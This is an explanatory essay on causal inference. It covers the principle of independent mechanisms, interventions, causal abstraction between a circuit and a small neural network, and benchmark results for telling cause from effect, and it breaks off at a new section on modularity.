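# The principle of independent mechanisms, modularity in causal models, and mechanisms that depend on the distribution

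## Causal models, mechanisms and alignments between levels

The principle of independent mechanisms is the assumption that the processes generating a causal system's variables neither influence one another nor carry information about one another. With two variables, a cause and an effect, this means the process that turns the cause into the effect does not depend on the distribution of the cause. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, a textbook on learning causes from data, trace the principle to early econometrics, where economists wanted equations that would stay the same when other parts of the economy changed. They also warn that some systems violate it, for instance where design or evolution has tuned the mechanisms to one another.

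Whether a system seems to obey the principle of independent mechanisms can depend on how we describe it. For example, we can describe a computer as a list of memory bits or as a running program, and a relation that changes in one description may stay fixed in the other. Judging such cases requires a formal definition of a causal model and a test for whether two models at different levels of detail describe the same system.

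### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each one. The rule computes the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything outside the model that bears on that variable. Peters and colleagues use the altitude $A$ of a city and its average annual temperature $T$:

$$A := N_A, \qquad T := f(A, N_T).$$

The sign := means assignment, as in a computer program. The right-hand side produces the left-hand side, and one may not rearrange the line to solve for $A$. The two noise terms are statistically independent. To generate a city from the model, one draws a value for each noise term, sets the altitude, and then computes the temperature.

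The rule for a variable is called its mechanism. Researchers also use the word for the conditional distribution $p(t \mid a)$, the spread of temperatures at each altitude, which follows from the rule and the noise together. The rule contains slightly more information than this distribution. Suppose $C$ and $E$ are each 0 or 1, and $E$ takes either value with equal probability whatever the value of $C$. In one model, $E$ copies the result of a fair coin toss. In another, the coin determines whether $E$ copies $C$ or reverses it. Both models give the same conditional distribution and the same results for every experiment on $C$. They differ only in what $E$ would have been on a particular occasion had $C$ been different. The conditional distribution is therefore enough to predict the effects of interventions.

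A joint distribution of two variables splits into factors in two ways:

$$p(a,t) = p(t \mid a)\,p(a) = p(a \mid t)\,p(t).$$

Both are correct as arithmetic, but only the first follows the arrow from altitude to temperature. It has one factor for whatever put the cities at their altitudes and one for the physics that gives a place at a certain altitude its temperature. This is the causal factorisation. With more variables it becomes

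$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $x_i$, its "parents". The formula needs noise terms that are jointly independent and a model without causal loops. Data from a single population will not reveal which factorisation is the causal one unless the researcher adds assumptions. For any joint distribution of two real-valued variables, Peters and colleagues prove, one can write down a structural causal model with the arrow pointing either way.

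### Interventions

An intervention changes one or more mechanisms, producing a new model with its own distribution. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives a general form in which the new assignment may have different causes, function and noise. A hard intervention replaces the mechanism with a constant. For example, $do(T := 10)$ sets the temperature to 10 degrees whatever the altitude. A soft intervention replaces the mechanism with another function, and the variable usually still depends on its causes. *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions* treats soft interventions as more realistic in many settings, since experimenters can often influence a variable whose value they cannot fix.

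A worked example from Peters and colleagues shows what interventions do. Let

$$C := N_C, \qquad E := 4C + N_E,$$

where both noise terms follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Left alone, $E$ has mean 0 and variance 17. The hard intervention $do(C := 2)$ gives $E$ a mean of 8 and a variance of 1. The hard intervention $do(E := 2)$ does nothing to $C$, which keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1, and the same would be true if the experimenter set $E$ to 314 million.

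Among units where we observe that $E$ equals 2 without intervening on it, $C$ has mean 8/17 and variance 1/17, because an effect is evidence about its cause. So conditioning on a variable and intervening on it can give different answers, and only the answer from intervening depends on which way the arrow points.

### Value, distribution and mechanism

Much of the confusion about independent mechanisms comes from failing to distinguish a variable's value, its distribution and the mechanism that produces it. In the example above, the value of $C$ is a number, such as 2, for a single unit. The distribution of $C$ describes the whole population and has mean 0 and variance 1. The mechanism for $E$ is the rule "multiply $C$ by four and add noise".

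The value of $E$ depends on the value of $C$, which is what it means for $C$ to be a cause of $E$. The distribution of $E$ also depends on the distribution of $C$. If the mean of $C$ changes to 3, the mean of $E$ changes to 12. Both facts are consistent with the principle, because the rule is still "multiply by four and add noise", and a unit with $C = 2$ still has an expected $E$ of 8.

Compare a teacher who grades on a curve. Here the rule might be

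$$E := 4(C - m) + N_E,$$

where $m$ is the mean of $C$ in the class. As long as that mean is 0, this model and the earlier one have exactly the same joint distribution, and no amount of data from that class would separate them. Now let a stronger class arrive, with a mean of 3. The fixed rule gives an average $E$ of 12, while the curve gives an average of 0. A student with $C = 2$, who could expect 8 in the old class, can now expect −4. Nothing about the student has changed. The function from $C$ to $E$ has changed because the distribution of $C$ did, and that makes it a distribution-dependent mechanism.

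Peters and colleagues make a similar distinction in terms of information. An effect contains information about its cause, but under the principle, the mechanism producing the effect should contain no information about the mechanism producing the cause. The curve breaks this rule because anyone who knows the exact grading function, including its $m$, also knows the class average.

### Two descriptions of one system

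A litre of gas holds around $10^{22}$ molecules, so almost everyone who works with gases models temperature and pressure instead of individual molecules. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example: we can model computer hardware as operations on bits or, with less detail but no less precision, as the assembly code it runs. In both examples, the more detailed description is the low-level model and the simpler one is the high-level model.

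An alignment connects the two levels by mapping low-level states to values of the high-level variables. For instance, it might map a certain arrangement of bits to "register 3 holds the number 7". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also uses the term "alignment", while Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, use "abstraction function". In the simplest alignments, each high-level variable has its own fixed group of low-level variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this kind as "perhaps the paradigmatic" one.

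Anyone who claims that two causal models at different levels match must state which interventions the claim covers and how they correspond, as well as how the states map. An election example from Beckers and Halpern shows why. Their low-level model has 99 voters, two campaign advertisements and a vote count. The high-level model sorts the voters into three groups of 33, whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way. Of the votes, it keeps only each group's total and the winner. The alignment adds up the votes in each group. Running an advertisement is an intervention that makes sense at both levels. But forcing voter 3 to vote in favour matches no high-level intervention, because it fixes one vote in a group and leaves the group's total open. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) makes the general point that when an alignment combines variables, some low-level interventions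 are only partial interventions on a high-level variable.

With that in place, the test is simple to state. Start with a low-level intervention. One can carry it out in the low-level model, see what happens, and translate the result upwards. Or one can translate the intervention first and carry it out in the high-level model. The two routes must end in the same place. Write $\tau$ for the alignment, $\omega$ for the map between interventions, and $L_i$ for the low-level model after intervention $i$. The condition is then

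$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that the claim covers. When it holds, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the low-level one.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced the condition as "exact transformation". Their version compares probability distributions, whereas the equation above compares single outcomes. They also require $\omega$ to map at least one low-level intervention to every high-level intervention, so that each high-level intervention corresponds to something a person could in principle do. And if one low-level intervention merely adds a step to another, the same must be true of their translations under $\omega$. Otherwise the high-level model could represent an action and an addition to it as conflicting.

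### A circuit and a network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example in which the high-level model is a circuit with four binary inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, and three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Gate $B_1$ takes $A_1$ and $A_2$ as inputs, $B_2$ takes $A_3$ and $A_4$, and $C$ takes the outputs of $B_1$ and $B_2$. The circuit therefore outputs 1 if both pairs of inputs match or neither does, and 0 if only one pair matches.

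The low-level model is a small neural network with thirteen variables: four inputs $X_1$ to $X_4$, two layers of four units each, and an output $Y$. Each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation with the name ReLU. The units of the first layer are

$$H_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(X_1 - X_2), \quad H_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(X_2 - X_1),$$
$$H_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(X_3 - X_4), \quad H_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(X_4 - X_3).$$

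If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the sum $D_1 = H_1 + H_2$ is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it does not. $D_2 = H_3 + H_4$ does the same for the second pair. The rest of the network works out to

$$Y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|D_1 - D_2| - 0.99\,(D_1 + D_2)\big).$$

(The paper prints the two weights of 0.99 without their minus sign, and the example fails without it.)

The alignment pairs each $A_i$ with $X_i$. It assigns $B_1$ the value 1 when $H_1$ equals $H_2$ and 0 otherwise, and assigns $B_2$ a value in the same way from $H_3$ and $H_4$. It assigns $C$ the value 1 when $Y$ is zero. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second layer.

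For the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the circuit has $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, so $C = 0$. The network has $D_1 = 0$ and $D_2 = 1$, so $Y = 0.01$, which also translates to $C = 0$. The hard intervention $do(B_2 := 1)$ on the circuit puts both gates feeding $C$ at 1, so $C$ changes to 1. The matching intervention on the network sets $H_3$ and $H_4$ to 0 and leaves the inputs unchanged. $D_2$ then drops to 0 and $Y$ becomes 0, which translates to $C = 1$, as in the circuit.

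The output depends on the first layer only through $D_1$ and $D_2$, so four cases cover every binary input and every matching intervention on the two middle gates.

| $D_1$ | $D_2$ | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $Y$ | $C$, translated from the network | $C$, computed by the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

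Geiger and colleagues restrict the alignment to values that some input actually produces. The match is exact for those values, but the alignment is undefined for any others, and extending the equality rule to them gives wrong answers. For example, suppose an experimenter sets $H_3$ and $H_4$ both to 1, which no binary input can do because $X_3 - X_4$ and $X_4 - X_3$ cannot both be positive. The two units are equal, so by the rule above $B_2$ should count as 1, and with a matched first pair the circuit gives $C = 1$. But $D_2$ is now 2, so $Y$ comes to 0.02, which translates to $C = 0$.

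### A mechanism that changes or an alignment that changes

Whether two models match thus depends on the range of inputs, and can also depend on their probabilities. Beckers and Halpern show that, under the distributional version of the condition, any two unrelated models can count as exact transformations of each other. This happens when each model has a distribution that puts all the probability on a single setting of its outside variables, and no interventions are allowed. There is then only one state to translate, so some map always translates it correctly. To rule this out, they require the match to hold for every distribution over the low-level model's outside variables, which they call a uniform transformation.

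People who study real systems can seldom check every distribution. They fit a high-level model and an alignment to a computer under one workload, or to a network on one sample of inputs. Later the workload changes, and the model and alignment no longer fit. One explanation is that a mechanism has changed, as the grading rule did when the stronger class arrived. Another is that every mechanism at both levels is unchanged, but the map between the levels now picks out the wrong states. The two can look the same from the high level, but only the first is a failure of independence in the system. When does a mechanism change with the distribution of its inputs, and when does only the alignment change?

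## Altitude and temperature: a mechanism that ignores how its inputs are distributed

The altitude of a city affects its temperature in the same way whether its country has many high cities or few. Peters and colleagues use this example to introduce the principle of independent mechanisms. In their formulation, the process that generates a system's variables is "composed of autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". Each module is the mechanism of one variable, so a system with one cause and one effect has two modules, one that determines the distribution of the cause and one that produces the effect from the cause.

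Raising the ground under a city would lower its average temperature, but heating the city would not change its altitude. The distribution of city altitudes $p(a)$ may differ between Austria and Switzerland, since the Austrians and the Swiss may have founded their cities in slightly different kinds of places. But the air thins with height in the same way in both countries, so the same $p(t \mid a)$ should describe both. Peters and colleagues admit that this setting is idealised and that one could no doubt construct counterexamples.

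### Two countries with the same physics

Some invented numbers make the asymmetry visible. Suppose every city is either high or low, and either cold or warm. A high city is cold with probability 0.8 and a low city with probability 0.2. If a share $q$ of the cities are high, then by Bayes' rule

$$p(\text{high} \mid \text{cold}) = \frac{0.8\,q}{0.8\,q + 0.2\,(1-q)}.$$

If half of a country's cities are high, the probability that a cold city is high is 0.8. If only a fifth are high, high cold cities make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of all cities and low cold cities make up 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the probability falls to 0.5.

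| | Half the cities high | A fifth of the cities high |
|---|---|---|
| $p(\text{high})$ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| $p(\text{cold} \mid \text{high})$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $p(\text{cold} \mid \text{low})$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $p(\text{cold})$ | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| $p(\text{high} \mid \text{cold})$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| $p(\text{high} \mid \text{warm})$ | 0.2 | 0.06 |

A geographer who has described one country and wants to describe the other has to replace one number if she works from altitude to temperature, but all three if she works from temperature to altitude. In 2021 Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues gave the name "sparse mechanism shift hypothesis" to the expectation that a small change in a distribution tends to alter only a few factors of the causal factorisation, though it may alter many factors of any other factorisation. This hypothesis goes further than the principle of independent mechanisms, which implies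 that a change in one mechanism is no evidence about the rest but doesn't limit how often several change at once.

One could also hold the reverse description fixed, but only by changing altitudes and physics together. Suppose the share of cold cities falls from 0.5 to 0.32 while $p(\text{high} \mid \text{cold})$ stays at 0.8 and $p(\text{high} \mid \text{warm})$ at 0.2. The share of high cities must then fall to 0.392, the probability of cold in a high city to about 0.65, and the probability of cold in a low city to about 0.11. People would have to build in different places while the atmosphere changed by exactly the amount needed to compensate. Peters and colleagues suggest that one could see such coupled interventions as themselves violating the principle.

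The asymmetry matters to anyone who takes a prediction rule from one country to another. A forecaster who has learned $p(t \mid a)$ in the first country, and sees only the altitudes of the second, has no reason to revise it. The mechanism might differ too, but the new altitudes are no evidence that it does, so the old rule is still the best candidate available. A forecaster who predicts altitude from temperature, however, can use the distribution of the effect, temperature, to correct her rule. If 32% of the new cities are cold, and she assumes that the physics is the same, she can work out that a fifth of them are high and that the probability that a cold city is high is 0.5 rather than 0.8.

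### No influence and no information

The principle makes one claim about influence and another about information. The claim about influence is that changing $p(a)$ leaves $p(t \mid a)$ unchanged, because no physical process leads from one to the other.

The claim about information concerns what a person could learn. Somebody who knows $p(t \mid a)$ exactly should be no better placed to guess $p(a)$. The variables themselves can still depend on one another, as Schölkopf points out in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019). (He treats the usual assumption of independent noise terms as a special case of the principle.)

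The two claims overlap, because mechanisms that change independently give no information about one another's changes. But the claim about information also applies to a single dataset in which nothing changes, as an example from Peters and colleagues shows. Let the cause $Y$ be 0 or 1, and let the effect be $X := Y + N$, where $N$ is normal noise with a small spread. A histogram of $X$ then has two humps, one around 0 and the other around 1. Someone who sees only the histogram can guess that each hump belongs to one value of $Y$, and therefore that $p(y \mid x)$ switches from one value to the other somewhere in the valley between the humps. So even within one fixed population, the distribution of the effect gives information about the reverse conditional. In the causal direction, learning that 30% of the $Y$ values are 1 does not help anyone guess how far $Y$ shifts $X$.

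This leads to a prediction about semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled examples may help when the task is to predict a cause from its effect, but they should not help when the task is to predict an effect from its cause. In that case they are extra samples of the cause alone, which should contain no information about the mechanism. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against published results in 2012. Peters and colleagues report that in every case where unlabelled data had helped, the task was to predict a cause from its effect, the variables had a common cause, or the causal structure was unclear.

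A toy example in the same book qualifies the prediction. A label is 1 for exactly one value of $x$ and 0 for all others, every value is equally likely to be the one labelled 1, and the learner has to guess which it is. The best guess is the rarest value of $x$, because a wrong guess there adds the least error, and the learner can use unlabelled data to find that value. Unlabelled data therefore improve the score in the causal direction, even though they contain no information about which function is the true one. The principle excludes only information about the mechanism, so unlabelled data can still be useful for other reasons.

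### Measuring the information in a mechanism

"No information" still needs a definition. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (Janzing, 2021) calls the principle informal and lists several ways to make it concrete. The phrase is hard to define because ordinary statistics measures information between random variables, whereas $p(a)$ and $p(t \mid a)$ are distributions, and a single population has just one of each.

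Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, solve this by measuring information in terms of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(s)$ of a string of bits $s$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The information two strings share is

$$I(s:t) = K(s) + K(t) - K(s,t),$$

which is the number of bits one saves by compressing them together instead of separately. If $p(c)$ is the distribution of the cause and $p(e \mid c)$ the mechanism, each written as a string, the principle becomes

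$$I\big(p(c) : p(e \mid c)\big) \approx 0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad K\big(p(c,e)\big) \approx K\big(p(c)\big) + K\big(p(e \mid c)\big).$$

The sign ≈ means equality up to an error that does not grow with the length of the strings. *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017) describes the same idea in terms of imitation. If two mechanisms were closely related, applying the second and then making a simple correction would imitate the first.

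The teacher's rule for grading on a curve, $E := 4(C - m) + N_E$, where $m$ is the class mean, fails this test. Suppose the mean has twenty digits that follow no pattern. Separate descriptions of the class and the rule must each contain those digits, while a joint description contains them only once and so saves about 66 bits. A joint description saves nothing if the rule is $E := 4C + N_E$, because that rule doesn't contain the mean.

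Algorithmic independence implies that describing the cause and then the mechanism takes no more bits, up to the same error, than describing the effect and then the reverse conditional. This suggests inferring the direction of causation by choosing the direction with the shorter description. But no algorithm can compute $K$, and a finite sample does not determine the distribution. The allowance for error also means that the condition does not constrain simple systems. In the city example, the numbers 0.8 and 0.2 take so few bits to write down that any overlap would fall within the allowed error.

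### The slope condition

Information-geometric causal inference, or IGCI, replaces Kolmogorov complexity with something one can calculate. It assumes that there is no noise, so that $Y = f(X)$, and that $f$ increases smoothly from $f(0) = 0$ to $f(1) = 1$. In the form given by Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, the condition is

$$\int_0^1 p(x)\,\log f'(x)\,dx = \int_0^1 \log f'(x)\,dx.$$

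Both sides are averages of the logarithm of the slope of $f$. The left side weights each point by the density of the data there, and the right side weights all points equally. If the two averages are equal, the log slope and the density are uncorrelated, which means the data do not concentrate in the steep or flat parts of the function.

Take $X$ uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and $Y = X^2$. The slope is $2x$ and the density is 1 everywhere, so both sides equal

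$$\int_0^1 \log(2x)\,dx = \log 2 - 1 \approx -0.31,$$

and the condition holds. Now treat $Y$ as the cause. The inverse function is $\sqrt{y}$, with slope $1/(2\sqrt{y})$. To find the density of $Y$, note that $Y$ is at most $y$ exactly when $X$ is at most $\sqrt{y}$, which happens with probability $\sqrt{y}$. Differentiating gives a density of $1/(2\sqrt{y})$, the same as the slope of the inverse function. The data therefore crowd towards 0, just where the inverse is steepest. The weighted average of the log slope is $1 - \log 2 \approx +0.31$, while the unweighted average is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \log 2 \approx -0.19$. The two sides differ by exactly one half, and the condition fails.

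In this example the distribution of $Y$ determines the function from $Y$ back to $X$. The general result is weaker. If the log slope and the density are uncorrelated in the causal direction, they are positively correlated in the other direction, unless $f$ is a straight line. One can therefore find the cause by computing the weighted average in both directions and choosing the direction in which it is negative. Without noise the two averages have equal size and opposite sign, as −0.31 and +0.31 do here.

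To justify expecting the condition to hold in nature, Janzing and colleagues showed in 2012 that it holds approximately with high probability if one draws $f$ at random, without regard to $p(x)$. Peters and colleagues describe such justifications as oversimplified and IGCI as a toy scenario, and they doubt that any single formula is the correct version of the principle. The condition also compares the data with a uniform distribution, but the principle does not require that choice, and one could use a bell curve instead. If $X$ is uniform, the condition holds for any $f$, because a constant density cannot correlate with anything.

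### Learning about mechanisms from many observations

A third version of the principle treats the mechanisms as unknown and concerns what can be learned about them from each observation. It builds on exchangeable sequences, whose probability stays the same when their members are reordered. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, illustrate this with two urns that hold different shares of black balls. Someone tosses a coin to choose an urn, does not say which, and then draws balls from it, putting each one back. The order of the draws does not affect their probability, but the draws are not independent, since every black ball is evidence about which urn was chosen. De Finetti proved in 1931 that every infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones has this structure, with draws that are independent given a hidden quantity.

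Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, extend the theorem to pairs $(X_i, Y_i)$. They add one condition to exchangeability: once we know the first $n$ values of $X$, the first $n$ values of $Y$ do not help to predict $X_{n+1}$. For binary variables, the two conditions hold exactly when

$$P(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_n,y_n) = \iint \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \psi)\,p(x_i \mid \theta)\,d\mu(\theta)\,d\nu(\psi).$$

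One hidden quantity, $\theta$, determines the distribution of the cause, and another, $\psi$, determines the mechanism. They are drawn independently from the probability distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, respectively, so learning about one gives no information about the other.

The cities illustrate the extra condition. Suppose we know the physics but not which of two equally likely countries we are in. Half the cities are high in one country and a fifth in the other. If the first city we visit is high, the next is high with probability about 0.41, whether the first is cold or warm. If we know only that the first city is cold, the next is cold with probability 0.43. Learning the first city's altitude changes this probability to 0.45 if the city is high and 0.39 if it is low, because the altitude is further evidence about which country we are in. So the condition holds from altitude to temperature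 but not from temperature to altitude.

*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) points out that exchangeable data, when they are not independent draws from one fixed distribution, can reveal a causal structure that such draws cannot. Brogueira and Figueiredo explain that a single exchangeable sequence is not enough to test the extra condition, because it supplies only one outcome for each variable. Guo and colleagues therefore use data from many environments, around a hundred in their algorithm, each with its own $\theta$ and $\psi$. In a population where both quantities are fixed and known, the theorem cannot be used, although the algorithmic version and the slope condition would still apply.

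### How well the methods find the cause

If these ideas are right, a program should sometimes be able to tell cause from effect without an experiment. The standard test is the Tübingen collection of cause-effect pairs, which Mooij and colleagues assembled from 37 datasets. It had 100 pairs when they published it and now has 108, including altitude and temperature, age and height, and the horsepower and fuel consumption of cars. For each pair, the program receives data points and has to identify which variable is the cause. A missing answer counts as wrong, and guessing scores 50%. Pairs from the same dataset share a total weight of one, so four weight measurements of the same shellfish do not count as four separate successes. The answers treated as correct come from background knowledge. *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* (2026) repeats a warning from the collection's makers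 that nobody established these answers by intervention and that some pairs may have a hidden common cause.

IGCI had scored around 80% on earlier, smaller versions of the collection. On the 100 pairs, Mooij and colleagues found that it did better than chance but scored well below 80%. When they added a little noise to the data, the original versions of IGCI with a uniform reference distribution dropped to chance. A method that looks for additive noise independent of the cause scored 63%, plus or minus 10. Mooij and colleagues conclude that some methods probably work, but that confirming this would take more pairs.

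The table gives weighted accuracy, in per cent, from three 2026 evaluations. Daniušis (2026), who was also the first author of the paper that introduced IGCI, compares eleven methods in *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference*. In *One Ruler*, Stienstra (2026) tests several methods under a single protocol that allows no tuning and requires an answer for every pair. *FoundCause* (2026) introduces a large pretrained model for causal discovery and compares it with older methods.

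| Method | What it compares in the two directions | Daniušis | Stienstra | *FoundCause* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGCI, uniform reference | log slope or entropy | 68.0 | 66.1 | – |
| IGCI, bell-curve reference | log slope or entropy | 56.3 | 54.5 | – |
| RECI | size of the prediction error | 73.6 | 70.7 | 63.7 |
| QCCD | description length, from predicted quantiles | 77.1 | – | – |
| SLOPE | description length, from fitted curves | – | 77.2 | – |
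| File compression | size of the compressed data | – | 74.7 | – |
| GRCI | dependence of the leftover noise on the cause | 81.6 | – | – |
| FoundCause | output of a pretrained network | – | – | 68.4 |

The published figures for these methods are often higher. SLOPE's headline score was 82.4%, for example, but according to Stienstra that count leaves out the pairs on which the method gave no answer. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) warns that GRCI, which has the highest score in the table, requires training on the benchmark itself. In that paper's comparison of 21 method versions, accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 73.3%, with SLOPE at the top. The pretrained model got 78 of 102 pairs right, or 76.5%, but only 68.4% with the weights applied. RECI's score varies by ten points between evaluations, about as much as the difference between most of the methods.

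The IGCI rows matter most for the principle because IGCI relies directly on independence between the cause's distribution and the mechanism. With the uniform reference, Daniušis gives a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 79%, which is above chance, but only slightly at the lower end. With the bell-curve reference, the interval includes 50%. The method's success depends on the choice of reference, and the principle gives no reason to prefer either one.

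A program can also identify causes correctly without detecting anything about mechanisms. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* notes that causes in the Tübingen pairs tend to take fewer distinct values than effects do, which a program could exploit. Mooij and colleagues found that just comparing each variable's range with its standard deviation was informative. Synthetic data have the same weakness. In tests by Daniušis, two rules that examine each variable separately, ignoring how the two vary together, scored at least 92% on five synthetic collections. One of these rules was IGCI with the bell curve. The other scored 26% on the real pairs, so whatever it detects in the synthetic data usually indicates the wrong direction in the real pairs.

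The file-compression method comes closest to the algorithmic version of the principle. Stienstra rounds both variables to 256 levels, sorts one by the other, and compresses the differences between neighbouring values with an ordinary compression program. The method has no fitted parameters and does about as well as SLOPE. However, it failed a preregistered test. Stienstra expected it to do no better or worse than guessing on noise-free, reversible relations, but it scored 27.6% on average, with 78% for one type of curve and 0% for another. He concludes that its score combines real signal with an artefact of the rounding.

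Brogueira and Figueiredo tested the causal de Finetti model in another way. They generated artificial pairs by drawing a distribution for the cause and, separately, a mechanism. They weighted the kinds of artificial pair so that nine existing methods would score about the same on them as on the real pairs in the Tübingen collection. A neural network trained only on the artificial pairs scored 67% on the real ones. This seems to support the idea that nature also draws the cause's distribution and the mechanism separately, although the real pairs did help to shape the training data.

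These results suggest that cause and effect leave different traces in many real datasets, and that methods inspired by the principle find some of them. It is unclear how much of this is due to independent mechanisms and how much to the way people choose, measure and round their variables.

### Mechanisms tuned to each other

The slope condition makes it easy to construct the exception that Peters and colleagues allow for, in which design or evolution has tuned a system's mechanisms to each other. Suppose the brightness $X$ of the scenes in front of a camera has density $2x$ between 0 and 1, so that bright scenes are more common than dark ones. An engineer wants the camera to use all its output levels equally often. The function that does this is $f(x) = x^2$. Its slope, $2x$, equals the density of the input, so the output is uniform.

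Brightness causes the output, but the slope condition fails in this direction. The weighted average of the log slope is $\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx +0.19$, while the unweighted average is −0.31. IGCI would therefore conclude that the output causes the brightness. The condition fails because the engineer looked at the distribution of the cause before choosing the mechanism, so anyone who examines the camera can infer that distribution.

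This case also shows that a mechanism can contain information about its input distribution without being influenced by it. If the function is fixed in the hardware, it reflects the distribution the engineer built it for, but the camera will still square the brightness when its owner takes it somewhere darker. If the camera instead recalculates the function from its recent pictures, the mechanism contains information about the distribution and also changes with it. Only the recalculating camera has a distribution-dependent mechanism. A suspiciously good fit between a mechanism and its inputs therefore doesn't show that the mechanism would change if their distribution did.

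### A beam aimed at its target

Peters and colleagues state a version of the principle for physical systems, in which the initial state of a system is independent of the dynamics that then act on it. For example, when a beam of particles all travelling in the same direction hits an object and scatters, the outgoing directions contain information about the object's shape that the incoming directions lack. Vision and photography depend on this, since light carries information about the things it has already struck.

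In the time-reversed process, particles arrive from many directions, strike the object, and leave in a parallel beam. The laws of motion permit this, and someone who knew the object's shape could aim each particle to produce it. The incoming directions, which are the cause, would then contain detailed information about the object that determines the mechanism, so the principle appears to be false.

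The book's reply is that only a machine or a person with knowledge of the object could prepare such a beam, so we should count the aiming as part of the mechanism and take the particles before they were aimed as the initial state. At that point they contained no information about the object. An initial state is by definition one that has not yet interacted with the dynamics, and the aimed beam does not qualify because preparing it already required knowledge of the object.

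With this definition, the principle is connected to the arrow of time. Janzing and colleagues gave the connection a precise form in 2016. Let $s$ be the initial state and $M$ the dynamics, and suppose that $M$ is reversible, so that $s$ can be recovered from $M$ and the final state $M(s)$. Up to small errors,

$$K(s) \approx K(s \mid M) \le K(M(s) \mid M) \le K(M(s)),$$

where $K(s \mid M)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $s$ when it has the shortest description of $M$ as input. The first step is the principle: if $s$ and $M$ share no information, then having $M$ does not shorten the description of $s$. The second holds because a program that prints the final state can go on to undo the dynamics. The third holds because extra input never makes the shortest program much longer. So the final state is at least as complex as the initial one. If one accepts Kolmogorov complexity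 as a measure of physical entropy, as some physicists have proposed, this says that entropy does not decrease.

### Does the repair rule out every counterexample?

One could fairly suspect that moving the starting point would answer any objection. Janzing and Schölkopf make a similar move for causal graphs in general. When the same complex rule generates two variables from their causes, Janzing and Schölkopf postulate a further causal link to explain the similarity. For example, two companies that sell T-shirts with nearly the same elaborate design probably did not arrive at it separately. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) describes the underlying picture, in which each mechanism is itself a node in a larger graph, with no arrows leading into it. If two mechanisms turn out to share information, one can always add an arrow to explain it.

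The principle still has some content as a claim about physics, because anyone who adds an arrow is claiming that a real process carried the information, and others can check that. Suppose a random device picks the object after the particles have left their source, too late for any signal to reach them. If the particles still came off object after object in a parallel beam, there would be no aiming for an added arrow to represent, and the principle would be in serious trouble. One such event would prove little, since it could be a coincidence. Peters and colleagues compare such coincidences to the Beuchet chair illusion, in which separate pieces look like a chair from one special viewpoint. A viewer who stands in a random place will almost never see the chair.

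The principle is easier to refute as an assumption about a particular model. Suppose a researcher has measured only the directions in which particles arrive and leave. If someone aimed the beam, the distribution of the cause in this model contains information about the mechanism, and a method that assumes otherwise may infer the wrong causal direction. A larger model that includes the aiming would satisfy the principle, but the researcher does not have that model and cannot tell from her data that she needs it. Peters and colleagues acknowledge a similar circularity for interventions. We may hope that "natural" interventions respect independence, but we must already know the causal structure to tell which ones are natural.

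By enlarging the mechanism, the researcher may also end up answering a different question from the one they asked. In the earlier example of the teacher's curve, if we include her look at the class average, the rule becomes "subtract the class mean and multiply by four". This rule is the same for every class, but its input is now the whole class's scores. A student who scored 2 and wants to know what grade to expect still needs the mechanism from a single score to a single grade, and that mechanism changes when stronger classmates arrive.

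## The carburettor: changing one equation at a time, and other meanings of modularity

Interventional modularity is the claim that a person can always change one of a model's mechanisms, which turn causes into effects, while all the others stay the same. The usual notation relies on this assumption, since $do(T := 10)$ replaces the equation for $T$ and leaves the other equations unchanged.

Some philosophers think interventional modularity is part of what makes an equation causal. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, thinks many ordinary machines lack it. One of her examples is the carburettor, in which the shape of a single chamber affects several equations at once.

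### Why causes might require separate changes

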